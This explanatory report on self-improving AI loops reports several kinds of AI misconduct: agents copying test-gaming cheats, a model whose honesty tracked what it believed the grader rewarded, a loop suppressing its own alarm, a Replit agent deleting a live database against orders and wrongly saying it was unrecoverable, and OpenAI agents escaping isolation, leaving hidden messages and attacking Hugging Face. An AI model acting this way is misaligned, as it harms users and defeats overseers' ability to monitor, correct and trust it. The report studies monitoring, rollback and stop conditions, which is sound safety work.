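- having to search again for settings that had already proved good
- getting different results when the same tasks come in a different order

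They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on programming problems for three rounds in a row, testing five methods of choosing the settings for each round. Only some of the methods used records of earlier rounds. Under four of the five, the model's peak score was lower in the third round than in the first. The exception was a fixed, cautious schedule that ignored results.

This evidence is thin because each method was run only once, and chance or ordinary forgetting could explain the lower scores. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to three runs per method, reusing the best settings from similar past tasks scored highest, but they could not statistically distinguish any two methods. The study gives the problem a useful name and a way to measure it, but does not show how common it is.

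*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose written instructions said that training for 100 passes through the data had failed and should not be tried again. The agent tried it at least six more times, usually reasoning that circumstances had changed. The analysis attributes the repeated attempts to the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, the lack of a lasting record of failures, and the agent's tendency to find excuses.

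Better memory can help a loop avoid repeating itself. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that directed a search for better programs and revised its own records as it went. On one task, the agent gave each worker a list of the edits already tried on the program that worker was to improve. Five of ten attempts then repeated a single idea, so the agent added the edits tried on all of that program's ancestors. When four workers on related programs still pursued the same idea, it began checking for repetition across the whole search. But the longer a loop remembers a false finding, the more often that finding can mislead it, so the loop also needs a way to correct its memory.

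### Traits that spread because they accompany success

Training can strengthen a habit that the evaluator doesn't reward, if the habit tends to occur in answers that score well. Suppose 20% of the support assistant's answers open with a compliment, and each round of training keeps 60% of those answers but only 50% of the others, perhaps because the answers with compliments also have clearer explanations. Compliments would appear in about 23% of answers after one round and about 61% after ten.

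*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread during training using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. The relevant term is the covariance between a trait and reproductive success, or in training, between a trait and reward. The first test used a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. As the equation predicts, traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that was absent at the start could not increase, so it is worth checking for small amounts of unwanted behavior before training.

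*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad habit instead of training against each symptom. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

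*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

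The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They took versions saved at different points in one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second copy's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With an early version, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

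On 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, while their choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little. The training run included no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. The result also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

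The amount or variety of training might explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model and finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. If this holds for real models, a company that broadens the support assistant's training to make it more reliable could also teach it to look for the grader. A successor model could then inherit the habit, which is more serious when the loop builds new AI models.

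### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Traits can spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. Agents could pass only by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test required, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

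Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents who could each see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

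An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. The record still included the rejected code, which showed a method that worked. The same risk applies to any loop that keeps its failures for later agents to learn from, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in its archive. A safer record would describe the cheat and explain why it is forbidden, but leave out the code.

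Warnings from honest agents worked surprisingly well when they came before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. So a gate that accepts one bad change can lead to further cheating that does more damage than the change itself.

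Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and made honest success impossible, so the conditions were harsher than in most real work. The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

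It is less clear whether the habit lasts. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% broke the rule again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This suggests that a loop could limit the spread of cheating by starting new agents often and passing on short notes instead of full conversations.

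### What theory says about a sealed loop

Two theoretical works consider a loop that receives no information from outside. Such a loop is more isolated than a closed loop, which may still receive input from thousands of customers a day.

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a fairly optimistic view in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He argues that an agent in a sealed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative enough and agrees with what the system's designers want, its experience covers enough ground, and it has enough capacity and computing power. The third condition is a matter of resources, but the first two are harder to meet because the system produces its own feedback and experience, and nobody outside corrects either if it starts to go wrong.

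*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Hector Zenil, 2026) treats repeated self-training as a mathematical process and argues that a model degrades in two ways as the share of outside data falls toward zero. The model loses variety, because each round learns from a finite sample of the previous round's output. Its representation of the truth also drifts at random, because there is too little outside data to correct it.

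The two arguments can be reconciled because Zenil's applies to models that learn by imitating their own output, while Schaul's allows for feedback on whether the output is good or bad. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. The rules of chess supplied correct feedback on every game, so AlphaZero met Schaul's first condition without any outside data. Some tasks, such as replying fairly to an angry customer, have no rules that supply such feedback.

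Neither work shows that a loop without human review must decay. Customers, payment records, running code and experiments all bring in information that the model did not produce. The theory leaves open how much of this information a loop needs, and what kind. For example, a payment record can correct a mistaken belief about refunds, but it doesn't stop the assistant's tone from drifting.

### What slows the build-up

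The best-supported remedy is fresh data from outside the loop. A company that retrains a customer support assistant can keep the original human-written conversations in every round and add new ones from real customers, labelled by their outcomes rather than by the assistant's own ratings of its answers.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the data. A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a loss of 0.1 points a day indefinitely. If it also compares each version with a copy from ninety days earlier, even a modest test will detect the accumulated loss of nine points. Testing every version on the same set of harmful requests would likewise have revealed the drop in the coding agent's refusal rate from 99% to 54%.

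Starting again from a clean version limits how far a fault can spread. A-Evolve-Training did this in every round, so a bad edit could not carry over to the next. Good edits are also lost unless an agent makes them again. A less drastic option is to check a saved tool or note each time an agent is about to use it for something new. Shao and colleagues recommend this for tools but have not tested it.

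When a new tariff makes a fixed test out of date, the company can run the old and new tests side by side for a month and score the ninety-day-old version on both. Otherwise, the company could mistake a fall in quality during the switch for a difference between the tests.

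## Releasing changes and watching their effects

Any check before release will let some harmful changes through. The damage depends on how many customers encounter them and how long it takes someone to notice. Companies have usually relied on a colleague to read each change first, but that safeguard is weakening even at companies that didn't intend to remove it.

### Why review gives way under volume

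Agents now produce work faster than people can read it. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its people. At the August ratio, checking all of the agents' work would fill every researcher's day if each hour of it took 20 minutes to check. At Anthropic, where AI writes over 80% of merged code, human review is already a bottleneck. Anthropic also points to GitHub, a platform where much of the world's software is developed. GitHub received about a billion code submissions in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

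*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. Active developers wrote an average of 21 changes a month early that year and 44 by April 2026. The total number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes.

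| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company also began allowing some changes to merge with only an AI review. Changes that received review comments moved no faster than before. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

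### What a revert rate can show

Despite the thinner review, developers did not later revert a larger share of changes. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would have had to undo much of the new code if half of it had been broken.

But the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts grows. By their estimate, reverts per developer rose 40% while all changes per developer rose 80%, so the revert rate fell by about a fifth. Customers suffer from the number of faults they meet, however many good changes the company also ships.

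A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues looked for patches too. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to start a new feature. These developers seem to have been doing more work in general, rather than more repairs in particular. The data did not show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and neither reverts nor bug fixes capture outages or code that has become harder to maintain.

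In a closed loop, a low revert rate could mean that there are few faults or that nobody is finding them. If a change made the support assistant quote the wrong notice period to customers on an old tariff, that change might stay in place for months. The company could tell which explanation is right by having someone examine a random sample of the changes that were not reverted.

Comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed changes are also easy to misread. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets low-risk changes merge without human review. It has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A fair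 test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and compare the two halves.

### A company that forbids code review

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team of three at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems. The team began in July 2025 with a rule against writing code by hand, and later chose to exclude human review as well. Ordinary tests proved unreliable early on, because agents passed narrow tests with code that simply returned "true" and could rewrite any test stored alongside the code.

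The team replaced review with three things:

- Scenarios, which are descriptions of how a customer would use the product from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase.
- A "satisfaction" score, which estimates the share of runs through those scenarios that would satisfy the user. AI models do much of the judging.
- Working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these, including failures too dangerous to try on the real service.

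In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a visit to the team in October 2025. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to hiring outside testers, which is expensive but works well, but also calls security software the last thing one would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

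Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a deeper problem with having the same kind of technology write the code and judge it. Human testers are useful partly because they have different assumptions from the code's author. The article also argues that customers can't interpret a satisfaction score, since no standard sets how high it should be, and that engineers who stop reading code may lose the ability to diagnose a serious failure.

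McCarthy gives no figures for faults or incidents that could answer these objections. According to Willison, agents built the imitations from public documentation and checked them against widely used client libraries. They therefore can't reproduce undocumented behavior or changes that a service such as Slack makes later. Adding AI reviewers would help, but even the best one tested by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, missed 28% of known bugs in open-source projects, and the reviewers did worse on a company's private code. Some faults will therefore appear only after release.

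### Keeping each change small

A loop can limit the damage from a bad change by changing only a little at a time. *Closing the Loop* (Sechdeva) describes such a loop at Salesforce, where an AI tool writes "skills" (instructions and reference files for other agents). Human reviewers kept making the same comments on these skills, so once a week the loop collects the comments, finds the recurring ones and edits the tool's own instructions to prevent those mistakes.

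The loop runs only if it has at least 15 newly merged skills to learn from and no earlier improvement is awaiting approval. Each cycle may make at most five improvements and modify at most 100 lines. The new version then goes through three kinds of test, and any regression aborts the cycle. If the version passes, a person reviews it.

The loop made changes in only two of its first six cycles. Then Salesforce's conventions changed, reviewers began to complain about outdated guidance, and the seventh cycle made five improvements. Sechdeva takes the cycles without changes as a sign that the tool had learned what reviewers wanted. That is plausible, but the loop would also stop making changes if tired reviewers began approving skills without comment, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Sechdeva accepts that a loop like this learns nothing from work approved without real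 review. This is hard to reconcile with the team's aim of eventually making the human reviewer optional, because the loop learns from the reviewer's comments.

A limit of five improvements a week also keeps human review manageable. At an hour each, they take five hours to read, compared with 875 hours for the support assistant's 875 accepted changes. The limit on lines is cruder, because one edited line that raises the assistant's refund limit from $50 to $5,000 could do more harm than 100 new lines of logging. The company should therefore also limit effects, for instance by having its payment system cap the total refunded each day.

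Meta also restricts its agents to prewritten prompts called runbooks, each for one type of change, such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review only after a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few human rejections. Each runbook has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Approved changes wait for a set period before merging, during which a person can still reject them.

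### A trial on some of the customers

Software companies often release a change to a small share of users first, and extend it to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 5% of customers get each new version of the support assistant for six hours. At 10,000 conversations a day, the trial covers 125 conversations, so a version that breaks the refund tool affects at most 125 customers, compared with 2,500 if everyone received it at once.

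A trial of 125 conversations will usually miss subtle harm. Suppose 10% of conversations normally lead to a repeat contact. The share measured in the trial would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a rule that halts the release at two standard errors above normal would act only when the share passed 15.4%. If a new version raised the true rate to 12%, the rule would halt its release about one time in eight.

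Repeat contacts also take days to arrive, so a six-hour trial misses most of them. A three-day trial would cover 1,500 conversations and detect the same rise about 70% of the time. But the loop accepts 125 changes a day, so each version would contain about 375 changes, making it much harder to find the one that caused the rise. To keep releases small and still measure them well, the company has to slow the loop down.

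Someone should set the halting rules before the trial begins, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once a release has begun. OpenAI's staff weighed their testers' unease about GPT-4o against good test results and went ahead. Strict rules, however, can cause too many false alarms. If a company makes 28 releases a week and checks ten measures on each, a threshold of two standard errors will cause about six false alarms a week, and an operator who has investigated those six may well ignore the next alarm. It would be more practical to set a higher threshold for most measures and reserve a low one for serious harms, such as payments to the wrong person.

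The company can also leave a small group of customers on an old version for several months to find out whether the changes accepted in that time have helped. If 2% of customers stay on the same version for ninety days, they will have 18,000 conversations, enough to reveal a difference of one percentage point in repeat contacts. Those customers miss any improvements, and someone has to keep the old version up to date with new tariffs and security fixes.

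### Pausing the whole loop

Halting one release doesn't help much if the loop keeps producing versions with the same fault. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a loop with conditions for pausing all further work. Over seven weeks, it merged at least 1,094 changes to two products for trading and analysing cryptocurrencies, at about 38 cents per change. It had no access to live systems or real money, and a person still decided what went into production.

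The loop works from a list of everything the product is advertised to do. For one product, the list came to about 1,000 combinations of features. An agent picks a combination, tries to use it as a customer would, and reports whatever breaks. Other agents write and review fixes. At the end of each round, regression tests check that the product still works, for example by running sample trades on a copy of a blockchain and comparing balances before and after.

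Five conditions can interrupt the loop:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The regression tests fail three rounds in a row | The loop pauses |
| An obviously bad input, planted as a check, passes the quality tests | The operator receives a warning |
| A quality measure declines three rounds in a row | The operator receives a warning |
| More than ten changes are waiting to merge | The loop works only on those until fewer than five remain |
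| Ten rounds pass with no output | The loop only monitors, and alerts the operator |

Roy counts only the last two as fully automatic, and both respond to the loop's workload. The lack-of-output condition worked as intended when the only remaining faults lay in code the loop couldn't reach. The loop recommended stopping instead of inventing work, and it resumed once someone had fixed the faults. But planted errors and declining quality, which are better signs of harm, produce only warnings. If nobody were reading those warnings, the loop would need to pause on them as well.

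Roy reports no regressions, but defines this to mean that the regression tests detected none, so the result depends on the quality of the tests as well as the product. For about 20 rounds, the sample trades on one product tested nothing because an access key was missing. Agents also sometimes resolved a conflict between two changes by silently undoing earlier work, which a person had to notice and restore.

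A pause condition also has to specify what it covers. After OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face (also reported by Fortune, 2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on one model, Astra. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59% the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. Similarly, if the support assistant's operator paused only changes to the assistant's instructions, agents could spend the freed time rewriting its tools.

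### Reading a sample

A company that can't read every accepted change can still read a random sample. If an engineer reads 5% of the changes, each harmful change has a 5% chance of being read. If there are 20 harmful changes, the chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. These figures assume that the engineer recognises every harmful change they read. An engineer who recognises half of them has a 40% chance of catching at least one of the 20, and a 2.5% chance of catching a lone harmful change.

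Reviewing a random 5% of the support assistant's 875 weekly changes means checking about 44, which is more than a full-time job at an hour each. If 50 of the 875 were harmful, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 7% of the time, so finding nothing wrong is only weak reassurance. Random checks are good at revealing widespread behaviour, such as agents disabling tests that get in their way, but they will probably miss a single disastrous change.

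The engineer would do better to read the riskiest changes first. Meta trained a model to predict which changes would cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues describe a setting at which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A model that worked equally well on the support assistant would flag about 88 of its 875 weekly changes. If 20 of the 875 were harmful, the engineer would expect to read 12 of them, compared with 2 in a random sample of the same size. If only one were harmful, the engineer would have a 60% chance of reading it instead of 10%.

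A model that learns from past incidents may give a low risk score to a new kind of harm. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies this as the main danger of sorting changes by risk, since a dangerous change with a low score skips the careful review it needs. A loop could make this worse if low-scoring changes go live more easily, because the harmful changes that survive will increasingly be those that look safe.

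It therefore makes sense to spend a little of the reading time on random changes from the unflagged group. In this example, 8 harmful changes remain among 787 unflagged ones. An engineer who read 20 of the 787 each week would have a 19% chance of finding a harmful one in a given week, and an 87% chance over ten weeks if the mix stayed the same. That is too slow to prevent the damage, but finding one would show that the risk model misses some harmful changes.

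### What to watch after release

No single measure covers everything that can go wrong after release. The support assistant's operator could watch three kinds.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for all customers | Refunds that arrive, and repeat contacts within a week | Arrives late and has many possible causes |
| Behavior on fixed probes | The same questions and harmful requests for every version | Covers only what somebody thought to include |
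| The loop's own rate of change | Changes accepted each day, and tests added or deleted | Doesn't show whether the changes are good |

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to overlook. The assistant's gate normally accepts about one proposal in eight. If it suddenly accepted one in four, the agents might have become much better at their work, or the gate might have stopped checking something. Someone should find out which before the extra changes go live.

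Probes can test the monitoring as well as the assistant. Roy's loop regularly planted bad items in its own quality checks to see whether they would be caught. Some were reports that were accurate but outdated. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of these, and judgments by AI models were erratic. Fixed rules eventually raised the figure to 100%. Because those rules describe the same patterns as the planted items, the result doesn't show that the checks would catch a new kind of outdated report. An operator has to keep writing new probes to keep the tests informative.

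Some harms take months to appear in any of these measures. A customer who received bad advice in March may not cancel until the contract ends in December, and a security hole does no visible damage until someone exploits it. Code can also gradually become harder to change. In one study Roy cites, open-source projects that adopted Cursor's AI editor added far more code in the first month. That gain had disappeared by the third month, but a 42% rise in the code's complexity persisted. Roy also cites a study in which models repeatedly refined the same programs, and the average number of vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 6.2 within ten rounds.

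Complaints and error rates would not have revealed either problem at the time. The operator can look for such harms by hiring people to attack the system every few months, tracking how long ordinary repairs take, and comparing cancellations with those among customers still on an old version.

### A monitor that the loop can't edit

A loop that can change its monitor may improve its results by making the monitor less sensitive, even without intent to deceive. In Roy's system, an alarm went off for nine rounds in a row. The loop concluded that the alarm was false and added a setting that suppressed it in local runs. It was probably right, but it could have silenced a real alarm in the same way. On one of the two products, the pass rate for factual checks rose from 76–91% to 100%. The loop was improving both the product and the checks during that time, so the rise doesn't show how much the product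 itself improved.

Companies differ on which changes need human review. Meta requires it for any runbook with "test" in its name, because changes to the tests could weaken every later check. Salesforce already merges changes to its evaluation datasets without human review, reasoning that they can do little damage. Meta's caution seems better justified, because a bad test example can let through any number of changes that harm customers, even though the example itself doesn't harm them directly.

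For the support assistant, the monitor and its logs should belong to a separate account whose passwords the loop doesn't have. Agents could still propose a new threshold or report a false alarm, but a named person would decide. The monitor should also halt the loop when data is missing, which would have stopped it after the first of the 20 rounds of empty tests. The separate account has to be secure even against an agent that is good at breaking into systems. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

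Separate accounts don't help if the assistant and the monitor run on the same model and so misjudge the same cases. Suppose the gate's AI judge and the monitor each miss 30% of faults. Only 9% of faults escape both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% escape if they miss the same faults, because the monitor then catches nothing the judge missed. With a shared model, a faulty update from the supplier can also damage the assistant and the monitor on the same day, and a customer's message that tricks one may trick the other.

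Even models from different companies may not judge independently. Roy had models from three companies debate 23 questions about design, code and strategy, and every debate ended in agreement, which Roy considers implausible. Roy now has each model write down its opening position before it sees the others'. A different model may also be weaker and miss more faults overall, which could cancel out the benefit of using it.

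## Stopping the loop and undoing its changes

When a release has harmed customers, the operator may have to stop the loop from making more changes, restore an earlier version of the system, and repair the bad version's effects outside the system. Stopping the loop depends on who controls it. Restoring an earlier version requires only a saved copy, but repairing outside effects depends on other people, such as a customer who has already acted on wrong advice.

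Suppose an edited instruction leads the support assistant to tell customers that cancelling costs $40, when it is free. If the operator stops only the loop, the assistant keeps using the faulty version and quoting the fee. If the operator restores last week's version but leaves the loop running, an agent may propose the same edit again, and the same gate will probably accept it. Even if the operator does both, customers who paid the $40 will still need refunds.

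### What a restore needs

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The company has to train the old model again, and may not get the same one |
| Harness | The old model runs with instructions and tools written for a newer one |
| Memory | The restored version reads notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Training data | Nobody can retrain the model without the bad examples |
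| Evaluator versions | Nobody can work out how the fault passed the gate |
| Lineage | Nobody knows which later versions, tools and notes the fault reached |

Weights take up the most space, but storing them is affordable. A model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping new weights for each of the 28 releases in a week would take about 1.7 terabytes. A company that rents its model holds no copy of the weights, so it can't go back to a version that the supplier has retired.

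Changes also differ in how long they last if nobody removes them. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer disappears when the task ends, weight updates made during use last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. An operator therefore needs a full history of even the smallest instruction files.

Memory is the hardest part to restore because it mixes facts about customers with lessons the faulty version drew. Restoring the memory from four days earlier would remove the bad lessons, but also a note that a customer has moved house. The company can avoid this by keeping customer records in a separate database and labelling every other note with the version that wrote it.

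Saving training data can conflict with privacy law, because customers in many countries can ask a company to erase their personal data. The company then has to delete those customers' conversations from its archive too, and can no longer retrain exactly the same model.

Nobody knows whether a saved version works until someone runs it. It may not be able to read the current order database, or it may need an outside service that has since closed. A company that keeps 2% of its customers on an old version to measure progress already tests that version. Other companies would have to practise restoring their saved versions.

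### Five hundred changes on top of the fault

Suppose the operator discovers the invented fee after four days. By then the loop has made 16 more releases, containing about 500 accepted changes.

The operator could, within minutes, restore the version from just before the fault. But if 64% of accepted changes are helpful, as in the earlier gate example, this would discard about 320 improvements along with the fault. It would also bring back every problem those changes had fixed, which might include a security hole.

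The operator can instead remove the one bad change and keep the rest. To find it, they can check whether the version from the middle of the four days quotes the fee, then repeat the search in whichever half contains the first faulty version. Nine tests are enough for 500 changes. This works if the test reliably exposes the fault and a single change caused it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, and a search like this would find only the last change needed to produce the fault.

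Later changes, such as a new tool for collecting the fee, may also depend on the bad one. If 2% of the 500 do, the operator has ten more to remove or rewrite. The resulting version has never run before, so it has to pass the gate like any other.

The company can combine the two approaches. It restores the old version at once to protect customers, then replays the 16 releases without the faulty change and tests each one. At half an hour per test, the replay takes eight hours, and the company keeps most of the 320 improvements.

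### When later versions have learned the fault

Removing a single change is feasible for text and code, which people can read and edit line by line, but much harder once the fault has entered the weights. Suppose the assistant trains every night on the day's successful conversations, and 200 of its 10,000 daily conversations mention the fee. After four nights it has learned from up to 800 of them and may quote the fee even without the instruction. Deleting the instruction and the conversations does not change the weights.

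The most reliable remedy is to go back to the weights from before the first night and train again on clean data. Filtering out the 800 conversations may not make the data clean enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained another model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened only when both models had the same starting point, as they normally do in a loop where each version is built from the last. It would therefore be safer to discard all 40,000 conversations that the faulty version wrote.

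Researchers in machine unlearning have looked for ways to avoid retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. To remove an example, the company retrains only the model that learned from it. If each day's conversations had their own part, the company could undo four faulty days by retraining four small models. But it has to set this up before training begins, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which makes the method a poor fit for large language models.

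Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted material, but tests suggest that much of it remains in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that such methods had supposedly removed. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts that were not in the retraining. Storing weights at lower precision, which companies often do to make a model cheaper to run, is a simpler way to undo the removal. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), it raised the share of "forgotten" knowledge that models still had from 21% to 83%. In an improvement loop, ordinary training or compression could bring back an old fault without anyone attacking the system.

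A more promising method trains a new model on the outputs of one that has been through unlearning, so that the new model learns the old one's behavior but not the knowledge still hidden in it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of this resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. That saving matters to a company that trains very large models, but for the support assistant, repeating four nights of training would be cheaper and more certain to work, provided the company has kept the weights it would start from.

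Most of this research concerns facts, and habits may behave differently. Habits are also harder to test for. An operator can ask the assistant about a $40 fee, but no equally simple question would reveal a slight reluctance to let customers leave.

### What a restore does not reach

About 800 customers were told about the invented fee. Some paid it, and the company can refund them. Others kept a contract they had wanted to end, and the company has to ask what they would have done otherwise. It can contact them only if it logged which version handled each conversation.

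Deleted data can be recovered if there is a copy the agent could not reach. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from those holding live data.

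The agent misjudged both the original action and the damage it caused. An operator who believed its report would have given up on data that was still there. If the agent had instead falsely reported success, the operator might have overwritten the last good copy. A person or a separate program should therefore check the backups directly.

Restoring a backup cannot make leaked data private again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which prevented further use of that model but could not retrieve any data that strangers had downloaded.

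Because such effects are permanent, a company may want to delay them. The support assistant could mark an account as closed and delete it thirty days later, or hold large refunds for a day. The delay helps only if it is longer than the time it takes to notice a fault, so a one-day hold would not have helped with a fault found after four days. Some actions, such as blocking a stolen card, can't wait.

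### OpenAI's stop in July and August 2026

OpenAI's response to the same attack shows that repairing a system does not necessarily stop what damaged it. In May and June, agents in training had found ways around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another. They left each other messages in a shared software service, which broke down under their activity on July 4. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and testing resumed. On July 8, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuilt service, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.

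The team restored the service based on an incomplete diagnosis. The models still behaved as before, and the restore lasted less than a day. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the messages in late May, but the people leading the July response did not know how significant the messages were.

The larger stop, which included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, came after a security alert on July 19. OpenAI shut down the container service used for training the next day and brought it back with tighter restrictions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued in mid-August while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. Some work on Astra, the company's next major model, continued during the stop, but most of Astra's computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safeguards.

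On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and moved it to more secure environments. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, which fell by only about 2%.

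The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes this as compute that "moved rather than stopped". That is accurate, but the restriction did reduce the use of the one especially capable model that OpenAI was trying to contain. Whether the shift was safe depends on which models received the compute. The model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, so models outside the Astra class are not necessarily safe. OpenAI had by then begun to require monitoring whenever models at Sol's level or above used tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

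A stop therefore gives people time to repair whatever it covers, while work elsewhere continues or even speeds up. A company that wants to slow its overall development has to limit its total computing power, and countries that agreed to a pause would have to do the same.

### What should trigger a stop

OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running on the July tests, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

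OpenAI sends its most serious alerts to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which work continues until someone shows it is dangerous. OpenAI aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the first suspicion, so about an hour could pass before a pause. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

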